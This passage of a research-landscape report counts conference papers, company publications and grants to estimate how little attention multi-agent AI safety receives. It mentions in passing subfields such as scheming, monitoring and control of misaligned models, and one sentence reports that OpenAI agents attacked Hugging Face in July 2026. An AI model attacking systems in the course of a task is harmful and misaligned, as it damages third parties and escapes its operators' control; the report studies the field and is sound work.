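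Staff estimates do not show a trend since 2023 either. For 2024 the reviewers gave only ranges, 10 to 50 full-time workers for the Center on Long-Term Risk and 1 to 10 for FOCAL, which are compatible with growth, decline or no change. The three cooperation entries with 2024 estimates total 21 to 110 people, compared with an estimate of more than 1,000, mostly at AI companies, for the ordinary work of training models to behave.

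The series is more reliable on the fate of particular agendas. In 2023, the Alignment of Complex Systems group's work on language model interactions was the agenda most directly opposed to the focus on single systems, but the 2024 edition listed it as inactive. Like the reliance on one organisation in the 2021 donor review, this suggests that a few small teams did much of the early multi-agent work. The new top-level heading in 2025 is a weaker sign of growth in multi-agent work. The reviewers say they changed their categories partly to reflect shifts in the field, so they presumably saw enough multi-agent work to justify the heading, but they filled it largely with work on human values and institutions.

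No 2026 edition appears to have been published by early October 2026, but the last two came out in December, so this does not yet mean that the series has stopped. After the 2025 edition, one of the reviewers wrote that they were thinking of updating it continuously instead of once a year. The team also expects the field to become too large for people to list by hand, even with help from language models.

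## What do counts of conference papers and company papers show?

The yearly reviews include only work that their compilers knew of or found. A count that starts from a fixed pool of papers, such as everything a conference accepted, avoids this weakness because nobody has to know in advance where the safety research is. A public tracker released in 2026 takes this approach for three leading machine learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). It covers every paper they accepted from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

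### Every paper at three conferences

The pool contains 55,794 papers, so the compilers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract. The model put every paper into one of four classes: AI safety, which the compilers describe as frontier and misalignment research; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale. The compilers revised their instructions to the model to fit their own criteria, and published the instructions along with the model's reasoning for each safety paper. Their write-up gives no error rate.

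| Conference year | Classed as safety | Safety share | All papers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |
| All years | 2,328 | 4.2% | 55,794 |

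Safety's share of accepted papers rose about 25-fold, mostly after 2023. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, while the total number of accepted papers grew by about a third.

A separate dataset supports the tracker's totals of accepted papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how published AI research deals with race and with harm to people, draws on 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its combined figures for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS match the tracker's totals for 2020, 2022 and 2023, and are one paper lower for 2024. They differ by 298 papers in 2021 and by 70 in 2025, too few to change the shares much. This comparison checks only the totals, so it doesn't test whether the language model picked out the right safety papers.

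The missing NeurIPS papers affect the 2026 count of safety papers much more than their share, because the share has been similar at all three conferences. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers in 2026 as it did in 2025, and 8.3% of them concern safety, it will add about 440 to the 999 safety papers already counted for 2026.

### Forty-five papers on multi-agent safety

The tracker's breakdown by subdomain pools all eight years. The percentages are arithmetic.

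| Subdomain | Papers | Share of safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
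| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

Multi-agent safety ranks ninth of the 17 subdomains, with 45 papers. The four largest subdomains account for 73% of the total. About one in every 1,240 papers the conferences accepted was on multi-agent safety.

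That figure is a minimum for the amount of relevant work, because it includes only papers that the language model classed as safety research and assigned to multi-agent safety as their single subdomain. A paper on training agents to cooperate that never mentions danger would probably go under general capabilities, and a study of how AI affects institutions might go under ethics and fairness. The model could also easily have put multi-agent safety papers under another subdomain, as the 2024 Shallow review did when it filed several studies of interacting models under red-teaming.

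The result is still in the same range as the figure from the 2025 Shallow review, in which two agendas on interacting AI systems had 3.1% of the listed outputs. The two counts used mostly different methods, but in both, work that safety researchers would label multi-agent made up a few per cent or less.

It is harder to establish whether the multi-agent share has risen. The project's website plots subdomains by year, but its published table gives only the pooled total of 45 papers, which is consistent with a rise or a fall. Even if all 45 had appeared in 2026, they would make up only 4.5% of that year's safety papers (own calculation), so the share cannot have risen very far. At a constant 1.9%, the 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022 would have included only about two on multi-agent safety. One extra paper would move the share for those years by almost a percentage point, so a trend line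 starting there would mean little. In their account of how the mix changed, the compilers name dangerous capability evaluations, scheming and monitoring as areas that grew from almost nothing, but do not mention multi-agent safety.

The table is even less informative about misuse and structural risks. "Biorisk" is the only label that names a possible misuse. Most of the others name a technique, so dividing them between misuse and misalignment requires further judgement. Policy and strategy, the labels closest to structural risk, together have 34 papers, or 1.5%. But few people who study arms races or competition law would submit to a machine learning conference. The dataset behind *Whose Safety?* includes 1,708 papers from venues on ethics and society and 14,605 from venues on natural language processing, none of which the tracker covers.

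The tracker also excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up much of safety research. Its compilers acknowledge this larger omission, which leaves out reports such as the one by Hammond and colleagues. Other subdomains are affected too. "Control", which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned, has a following among safety researchers but only nine papers in the tracker. The compilers suggest reading their numbers as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not as a description of the safety field. They also did not score papers for relevance to existential risk, because they found language models bad at judging it and people sometimes inconsistent. As a result, a narrow paper loosely connected to serious danger counts as much as a central one.

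### Who writes the safety papers

The compilers then searched the front page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check every match. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed connection to a listed group.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were connected to safety organisations or their funders. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve were connected, or 16%. The number of connected papers grew 30-fold, while the number of other papers grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. Nine papers make a poor starting point for a trend, so 2020 to 2025 is a better comparison. If the total of 600 connected papers is about right, some 445 of them date from those years, when the conferences accepted 1,320 safety papers. That is about a third, roughly twice the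 2026 share.

The search misses some connections, such as a mentor thanked deep in an appendix. The compilers estimate that it misses around 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. Even if all 45 papers they could not retrieve came from safety organisations, the share would be just under 20%.

When Critch or Hammond and colleagues complain of neglect, readers tend to think of the organisations that set out to work on catastrophic risk: the specialist institutes, the safety teams at AI companies and the funders who pay for both. About five in six safety papers at the 2026 conferences had no visible tie to any of them. The 1.9% for multi-agent safety therefore describes academic machine learning at least as much as it describes the safety community, and the published tables do not show how many of the 45 papers came from each. Changing the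 multi-agent share at NeurIPS would require persuading many university researchers who may never have heard the argument.

The organisations that remain prominent are mostly companies and training programmes. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The compilers classified non-corporate institutes more generously, which helps to explain Mila's high position.

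A second database suggests why the two populations might differ in what they study. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post, describes how a former quantitative trader started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and kept those that the language model Claude confidently judged to be about safety. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers. The trader thinks most of them have little substance, because academics write to be novel, to be cited and to get good jobs, not to reduce the chance of catastrophe. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it is close to the distinction that Riedel and Deibel tried to enforce with their rule about motive. Applying that rule to the conference papers would greatly reduce the number counted, and nobody knows how the multi-agent share would change.

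The database is also biased against multi-agent work. It would exclude an economist's study of bargaining between algorithms if the study never cited the safety literature. The method of collection also affects estimates of safety's share of AI research. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a project that maps research literature, puts safety at 2% of all AI research, about half the tracker's pooled share for the three conferences.

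### What the leading companies published, 2022 to 2024

Company papers deserve a separate count because a few firms build the most capable AI systems and can study them before anyone else. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Delaney, Guest and Williams, who wrote it while working at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway.

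The researchers looked for papers from January 2022 to July 2024. They went through the three companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server for papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept 80 papers, read the titles and abstracts, and put each paper in the category that fitted best, using a language model to check their choices.

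| Category | What it covers | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | Training AI on human preferences, including where people struggle to judge its output | 31 (39%) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turning a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand | 19 (24%) |
| Robustness | Keeping behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) |
| Safety evaluations | Testing whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 (11%) |
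| Power-seeking tendencies | Measuring and reducing a system's drive to acquire power | 3 (4%) |
| Honest AI | Getting systems to report what they believe and how they reasoned | 3 (4%) |
| Safety by design | Building new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees, such as formal proofs | 2 (3%) |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 (3%) |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Making simple models that misbehave, so that people can study them | 1 (1%) |
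| Multi-agent safety | Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limiting the harm that a misaligned model can do | 0 |

The 11 categories include multi-agent safety, but no paper was placed there. Critch and Krueger's ARCHES was one of the main sources for the categories. An error in the code had omitted some papers from the first version, and the summary of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* on the website of the think tank IAPS still gives the old figures of 61 papers and three empty categories. The correction added 19 papers and left two categories empty, including multi-agent safety.

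But Delaney and colleagues warn that the figure understates what the companies do. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and had released Melting Pot, a set of simulated situations that test whether agents cooperate. Its staff had also contributed to papers on norms and cooperation. The count missed this work because the first author worked elsewhere, DeepMind's website did not link to the paper, or the title, such as "Melting Pot 2.0", contained none of the search terms. The report cites four such papers from the period it covers. Adding all four would raise the share from zero to 4 in 84, or 4.8% (own calculation). Some of them are arguably ordinary research on multi-agent learning, which Critch thought mostly unhelpful for safety.

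Their scope excludes nearly all work on structural risk. They covered only research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale accident or misuse risks, and left out technical work on governance and "systemic" safety, which concerns the settings in which AI operates. Misuse is in scope but has no category of its own. Unlearning papers are mostly about misuse, and papers on robustness and safety evaluations are partly about it, so counting misuse papers would require sorting the papers again.

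### Why companies might leave it alone

Because companies don't publish all their research, Delaney and colleagues also asked which kinds of work companies have reason to do. They considered reputation, regulation and whether the research also improves the product.

Human feedback does well on all three because it makes chatbots less offensive, helps them comply with rules on harmful content, and makes them much more helpful. Multi-agent safety does well on only the last, since companies that sell AI agents will want those agents to work well with others. If harm comes from the interaction of several companies' systems, it may be unclear whom to blame, so each company's reputation is less at risk than when its own system fails, and regulators have a harder time writing a rule. Testing how rival systems behave together would also require rivals to cooperate, and some of them might worry about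 trade secrets or competition law.

The researchers concluded that multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities. A reader on LessWrong asked why they had not included control, which also had no papers and, as the reader understood their analysis, little commercial appeal. The thread contains no answer.

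The argument about blame applies best to agents from different companies, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 all belonged to OpenAI. When one firm runs many agents, which Critch and Krueger would call single/multi delegation, it has reasons of both reputation and usefulness to study how they interact. The incentive is much weaker in the multi/multi case, where each firm's agents serve their own side well and the damage falls on everyone else. If Delaney and colleagues are right, companies would study the single/multi part of the multi-agent category first and leave the rest to outsiders. They acknowledged that company leaders might care more than their companies' publications suggest, since Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

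### Objections from inside a company

After Stein-Perlman (2024, *IAPS*) posted the report on LessWrong, Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, estimated that it missed about half of the company's interpretability output in the period. He also found two papers in the data file that a language model had wrongly labelled as interpretability.

Delaney answered that GPT-4o had produced the labels in that file as a first pass, and that he and his colleagues had reviewed them and moved one of the papers to safety by design and the other to human feedback. Conmy's more serious objection was that the report had missed some work. He listed three papers that he thought clearly belonged, two blog posts of the same standard as some Anthropic updates that the report did count, and two more papers that would qualify if the report defined interpretability as loosely as it defined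 human feedback. Delaney agreed that the method had missed the papers, since their titles lacked the search terms and the company's website did not link to them. He declined to add them because correcting one company's list by hand would make the three companies harder to compare. He preferred to let each company decide whether to call its blog posts papers.

So the search caused more of the error than the sorting did, and the effect on the multi-agent figure is uncertain. Adding Conmy's seven items would raise the total to 87 and leave the multi-agent count at zero. If the search missed half of the papers on every topic, it would miss all of a set of four only about one time in 16, so the true count would be unlikely to be far above zero. But papers on cooperation are much less likely than papers on interpretability to have safety terms in their titles, so the search probably missed more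 than half of the cooperation papers.

Others in the thread doubted that counting papers was worth doing. Stein-Perlman called it crude because it ignores how good the papers are and sometimes overlooks valuable work that isn't a paper. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point and added that research outside the companies had probably contributed more to safety in total. Another commenter said they would not be surprised if outsiders had published more papers on unlearning alone than the companies had on everything in the report. These objections matter somewhat for measuring progress and less for measuring attention, although a count still treats a short update and a two-year project as equal.

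### A wider count, to March 2025

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger pool. It covered papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of them as "safety and reliability" papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

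They give the full pool as 9,439 papers, which makes safety and reliability 12.5% of it. That total may be too high. Their breakdown lists 6,104 generative AI papers from universities and 2,157 from companies, or 8,261 in all. Adding the 1,178 safety papers gives exactly 9,439, so either the breakdown leaves out the safety papers or the total counts them twice. If they were counted twice, the share would be 14.3% (my calculation).

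Both figures are well above the tracker's 4.2% for the three conferences, partly because the definition is broader. It covers technical and policy research over a product's whole life, including bias and unreliable answers. The broader definition also explains much of the gap between the 383 company papers here and the 80 in the report by Delaney and colleagues, as do the longer period, the two extra companies and the inclusion of papers with any company co-author. The two counts are not independent, because Strauss and colleagues took part of their Anthropic and OpenAI data from the earlier dataset.

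They criticize companies for studying models in the laboratory and neglecting what happens after release. Company work concentrated on alignment and testing, while universities came to do most of the research on bias. To measure the gap, they searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas: medicine, finance, commerce, copyright, misinformation, accuracy, disclosure and effects on users' behaviour. Papers in these areas made up 4% of company output and 6% of university output. The difference is smaller than their discussion suggests, and universities also appear to give these areas little attention.

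Misinformation is the area closest to misuse, since its search terms include phishing, spam and disinformation. It had 53 university papers and 8 company papers when each paper is split among its authors' institutions. That is 1.2% of all papers counted this way (my calculation), and only 38% of the misinformation papers counted as safety and reliability research. The search terms do not cover help with weapons or breaking into computers, so the figure leaves out much of what most safety researchers mean by misuse.

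None of the eight areas is conflict or collusion between AI systems, although Strauss and colleagues warn that the lack of research on safeguards will become more dangerous as AI agents begin to work together. Such work would have been hard to find in the pool, because papers from the main database had to mention a term such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" or "generative model" in their title or abstract. Much of DeepMind's research on cooperation concerns agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, without a language model.

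Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial incentives and to a philosophy of existential risk that locates the danger in the model itself. The second explanation resembles Critch and Krueger's complaint about single/single delegation, although Strauss and colleagues think existential risk receives too much attention. Both groups think researchers focus too much on one model in isolation, but they would redirect that effort to quite different problems, so a category for "neglected by the companies" would mix copyright lawsuits with conflict between AI systems.

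### Company research since then

No one appears to have published a count of company safety papers by type of risk for the period after July 2024, and the closest substitutes measure something else.

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, counted the companies' own publications to the end of 2025: 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which began only in 2023. He gave the titles to a language model, which estimated the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. In the curves he fitted for each company, safety's share of output fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. He had expected Anthropic to do best, and wondered whether its share fell because its product teams had started to publish more.

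Readers gave Finke better reasons to doubt his results. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which he had not searched. DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main language models, which makes safety a smaller share of its total. One reader argued that the companies rarely publish what improves their best models, so nobody can tell from the public record how they divide their effort. Finke accepted that he would need a second version. His confidence intervals also overlapped or nearly did. He did not sort the publications by type of risk, so Anthropic's work on misuse could have risen even if its safety share fell.

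For 2025, the Shallow review by Arb Research lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. The lists are headed "some outputs", and the reviewers did not divide them by risk. Stein-Perlman compiled a list of company safety papers for 2023 and 2024, a period that mostly overlaps with the one IAPS covered.

The category that had no company papers from 2022 to 2024 almost certainly had at least one by the end of 2025. *Distributional AGI Safety*, published that year by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is about how to keep large groups of interacting agents safe. It comes from one of the three companies, and its title would have matched a search for safety terms. The category's share of company safety papers in 2025 can't be calculated because the total is unknown.

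## What do grant records show?

Grant records show attention to a topic earlier than papers do, because funders usually choose projects long before the results appear. They also list how much money each project received, but they contain very little about the research itself.

A typical grant entry gives the recipient, amount, date and a few words of purpose. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety and now called Coefficient Giving, recorded a $2.6 million grant to the research group EleutherAI in November 2023 for "interpretability research". Its entry for a $6.9 million grant to Epoch, which studies trends in AI, gives the purpose as "general support". Neither entry includes a threat model, though one could guess at it from what each group does.

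Much of the grant money pays for organisations, salaries and training, and the recipients decide later which risks to work on. Open Philanthropy saw one of its early AI grants, made in 2015, mainly as a way to help the field of AI safety grow. A grant's stated purpose can also be misleading. Open Philanthropy recorded another grant, of $100,000, as general support for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, but expected the institute to use it mainly to run a call for technical research.

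### The 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute produced the earliest list of AI safety grants long enough to sort by hand. Elon Musk pledged $10 million for the programme in January 2015. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015) announced that most of the money would pay for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Nearly 300 teams applied and the institute chose 37. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives the planned total as about $7 million, while its archived page for the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

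The table is this report's own count of 23 of the 37 grants, classified using their titles and summaries. Including the other 14 could change the proportions.

| Main subject | Grants | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical work on AI systems | 12 | Learning human preferences; coping with unfamiliar situations |
| Policy, law and strategy | 5 | Liability for harm done by autonomous agents; forecasting |
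| Economics | 2 | Keeping AI's economic effects beneficial; a summit on the future of work |
| Weapons | 1 | Keeping AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control" |
| Other workshops and training | 3 | Rationality skills for AI researchers |

About half of these grants were technical, but the money was less weighted toward technical work than the number of grants was. The institute recommended $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the total across 37 grants, for a strategic research centre under Nick Bostrom at Oxford.

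None of the 23 grants had interaction between AI systems as its main subject. The closest was a grant to MIRI whose abstract lists cooperation among several agents as one sub-problem, alongside others such as how to build an agent that does not resist correction. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, received a 2015 grant to build moral judgement into a single AI system. Six years later, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave him $500,000 to set up FOCAL, the game theory lab that later appeared in the Shallow reviews. Anyone who sorted grants by recipient could easily mistake his 2015 grant for multi-agent research.

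### Totals for the main funds, 2014 to 2024

An overview of the main funds' spending, last updated in January 2025, defines AI safety more narrowly than the institute did. It counts research on existential and similar risks from advanced AI, and leaves out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. This definition would exclude both economics grants from 2015 and some research on misuse. Funders now sometimes make the same distinction. Schmidt Sciences, which has its own AI safety programme, gave more than $3 million to 19 studies of AI's effects on work through a different programme, according to Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026).

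By the overview's estimates, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, spent about $4.3 million. Together they spent roughly $80 million, compared with an earlier estimate of $9 million for the whole field in 2017. The overview gives total spending for several years but doesn't divide it by type of risk.

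Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was $257,000, but its average was $1.67 million, more than six times as much. An area's share of the money therefore depends heavily on a few large grants.

Grant databases leave out some spending. The overview estimates from team sizes and salaries that four AI companies spent $32 million a year on their safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Some entries may also overstate what researchers received. The overview counts $32 million of grants from the FTX Future Fund from February to August 2022, but notes that the fund, which collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that November, may not have paid all of them.

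### Open Philanthropy's grants, sorted by name

An October 2024 analysis sorted the grants in Open Philanthropy's database by research area. It counted every grant listed under risks from advanced AI as technical safety, except those for policy. The author spent a few hours on the work, classified most grants by name alone, and said the result certainly contained errors.

Technical safety grants totaled $28 million in 2024, and 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do. Most of those grants came from a single call for better benchmarks of language models. The remaining grants had fallen steeply.

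| Year | Technical safety grants, excluding evaluations |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

The 2024 figure appears to extrapolate to the full year from the roughly $9 million granted by October. A shortage of staff could explain part of the 83% drop in two years, although the drop looks like a change of priorities. In September 2023, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker wrote that all its teams working on AI were understaffed. She was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical safety.

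None of the research areas in the post was multi-agent risk or misuse. The post named evaluations, interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting and field building, with "Multiple" and "Other" for the rest. A grant to a game theory group would probably have gone under theory or "Other". Benchmarks in which several models negotiate would have counted as evaluations, as would tests of whether a model can help someone hack a bank or make a weapon. Research on preventing prompts that bypass a model's safeguards would have gone under robustness. Most studies of arms races or competition between companies would have been excluded as policy work at the first step.

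So the 68% for evaluations could include a lot of work on misuse, and a grant's name would often not show it. The author worried instead that very few grants went directly to making AI systems aligned or controllable. If that is right, research on aligning a single system was also short of money from this funder in 2024, so multi-agent research was not losing out to it.

The two analyses of the same database are also hard to reconcile. The January 2025 overview gives $46 million for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023, while the October analysis gives $43.4 million without policy or evaluations. Both can be right only if policy and evaluations together received less than $3 million that year, or if the analyses cover different grants, which seems more likely.

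### Money set aside for multi-agent work

The clearest example of earmarked money comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving advanced AI. It listed 12 grants up to December 2024 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024) and added five in July 2025 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). The 17 grants total about $3.7 million, at round exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and 10 cents to the Swedish krona. The smallest, £10,000, paid for research on agents that steer how their opponents learn. The two largest, $500,000 each, funded FOCAL and a Stanford project on how people judge whether an agent has helped or hindered another.

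Most of the grants run for more than a year, so the yearly totals depend on how the money is assigned to years. The left-hand column below counts the whole sum in the year a grant begins, and the right-hand column divides it equally among the calendar years the grant covers. All the figures are calculated from the foundation's lists.

| Year | Whole sum in first year | Spread over the grant's years |
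| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $0.72 million | $0.17 million |
| 2022 | 0 | $0.17 million |
| 2023 | $0.91 million | $0.51 million |
| 2024 | $1.88 million | $1.27 million |
| 2025 | $0.20 million | $1.18 million |

Earmarked funding falls by about 90% between 2024 and 2025 in the left-hand column, but by 7% in the right-hand column, because laboratories were still spending money they had won in 2024. Both columns understate funding for 2025, since the Cooperative AI Foundation had made four more grants that year but had not yet published them.

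Counting multi-year grants in full in the year they were awarded probably also exaggerates the fall in Open Philanthropy's technical grants, though no one appears to have recalculated them by spreading each grant over its term. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley $11 million over five years. A database that records the whole sum in 2021 shows a peak that year and nothing from the grant in the next four, though the centre could have spent about $2.2 million a year.

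Some of the foundation's grants fall outside multi-agent risk as Hammond and colleagues define it. Of the seven grants that began in 2024, one of $233,264 funds research on how an AI system can serve a group of people with different preferences, which Critch and Krueger would call multi/single delegation. Another, of $213,707, is meant to help human negotiators in humanitarian crises. Leaving out both reduces the 2024 total from $1.88 million to $1.43 million. A later grant funds a peace researcher at Uppsala University to measure how well AI systems can coerce people, and its summary lists misuse among the dangers.

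Other funding for multipolar work is harder to trace. In November 2024 the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, named safe multipolar scenarios as a focus area for its AI safety grants, but naming a focus area does not reserve money for it. The institute had committed $1 million to $1.2 million to its whole AI safety fund in 2023. Even if a similar amount had gone entirely to multipolar work, it would have been about as much as the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants funded in a year.

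Some earmarked money also goes to general programmes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes a partnership with the MATS training programme and a cooperative AI track within the PIBBSS fellowship, which applies ideas from biology and the social sciences to AI risk. Another funder's record of a grant to either programme might include only the programme's name.

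### The $10 million call of 2026

On 11 June 2026 five organisations announced up to $10 million for multi-agent safety, the largest sum earmarked for it in these records. That is nearly three times the combined value of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 17 published grants. The five are Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google's charity Google.org and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research.

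Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) supports much of the critics' case about the company's work. It states that the company has "focused on making individual AI models more capable, helpful and safe" for the past decade, and that most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation. The call asks for realistic test environments, studies of how groups of agents behave, secure ways for agents to identify themselves and make commitments, and methods for monitoring agents after release.

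The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* calls for research on risks among agents that belong to different owners, although most of today's multi-agent systems are teams that one company or person controls. The foundation expects the market to take care of some problems and others to "fall through the gaps". Delaney and colleagues predicted much the same in 2024.

Each grant will last one or two years and be worth up to $1 million. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to announce the winners in the autumn. They do not appear to have published a list by early October, so the $10 million is still the maximum total for future grants.

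Two public programmes are harder to classify. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme supports ways for AI agents to make secure agreements with each other, and the agency's *Funded projects* page lists it as still open for funding. Whether that counts as safety research depends on who is classifying it, since secure agreements would also help companies sell more agents. Business Today reported in *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* that the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, had more than £27 million by February 2026, including $7.5 million from OpenAI. The fund's subjects include game theory and economics, but none of the money is reserved for multi-agent risk. Game theory can also help people supervise a single model, for example by having two copies of it argue opposite sides of a question.

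### A lower and an upper figure for 2025

The earmarked money can be compared with the field's total using a bulletin for people seeking AI safety funding, compiled in mid-2026. Many of its figures are estimates. It lists 2025 funding of $400 million from Coefficient Giving, $60 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, $35 million from SFF, $30 million from the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures, $10 million from Schmidt Sciences and $6 million from the funding platform Manifund. These add up to $541 million, nearly three quarters of it from Coefficient. The sum leaves out a few smaller funds.

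A separate analysis of SFF's 2025 round used the websites of all 89 organisations that SFF recommended for funding to assign each to one or two causes. Organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI received $28.2 million, and including every organisation that did some AI work raised the figure to $30.6 million. The analysis used the midpoint, $29.4 million. The bulletin's $35 million therefore appears to cover SFF's whole round, including grants for biosecurity and other causes, but correcting it would reduce the $541 million by only about 1%.

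The SFF analysis doesn't divide AI funding by type of risk either. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and certification of data centres. Such rules would constrain all developers at once, so some of SFF's grants probably relate to structural risk.

The same method gives a lower and an upper figure for multi-agent work, but the gap is much wider because few organisations work only on multi-agent risk and many do a little. The lower figure below counts only the Cooperative AI Foundation's published grants. The upper figure adds all the money from Macroscopic, which lists cooperation between advanced AI systems as one of its three AI priorities, along with misuse and AI welfare.

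| Multi-agent money in 2025 | Amount | Share of $541 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower: published grants that began in 2025 | $0.2 million | 0.04% |
| Lower: all published grants, spread over their years | $1.2 million | 0.2% |
| Upper: the $1.2 million plus all of Macroscopic's money | $31.2 million | 5.8% |

The 0.2% is the better lower figure because it does not depend on when a grant started. It still underestimates multi-agent funding because it leaves out unpublished grants and anything other funders gave for this work. The comparison is also uneven because the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* call accepted only research proposals, not education or advocacy, while the $541 million includes training programmes and general support for organisations.

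The upper figure counts Macroscopic's grants generously and omits some grants from other funders. If Macroscopic divided its money equally among its three priorities, which is only a guess, the total would be about $11 million, or 2%. A true upper bound would also include every Coefficient or SFF grant to an organisation with any multi-agent project, but no one has published such a list. Coefficient's 226 public grants averaged about $1.8 million, so three average grants to such organisations would add a percentage point. If one of Coefficient's largest grantees started a small multi-agent team, the upper bound would rise sharply even though the research had hardly changed.

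The choice of total affects the share just as much. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants that began in 2024 were worth $1.88 million. Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants came to about $34 million for the year if they continued at the same rate after October. On that assumption, the foundation's grants would make up 5% of the two combined. This share is far above the 0.2% for 2025, mainly because the 2025 total covers more funders and more kinds of work.

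Adding up funders' totals can also count money twice, because some funders give to each other. In 2015 Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's grant round. The institute's total of about $7 million already includes that contribution, so adding the two would overstate the money available to researchers by 17%. Open Philanthropy also supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and the January 2025 overview subtracted those payments to avoid double counting.

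The chains of grants between funds have since grown longer. The Long-Term Future Fund is one of the backers of Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026. A dollar could go from Coefficient to the Long-Term Future Fund, then to Lightcone Commons and finally to a researcher, and someone who added up all three funds' records would count it three times. Repeat counting among general funds inflates total funding and makes multi-agent work's share look smaller than it is.

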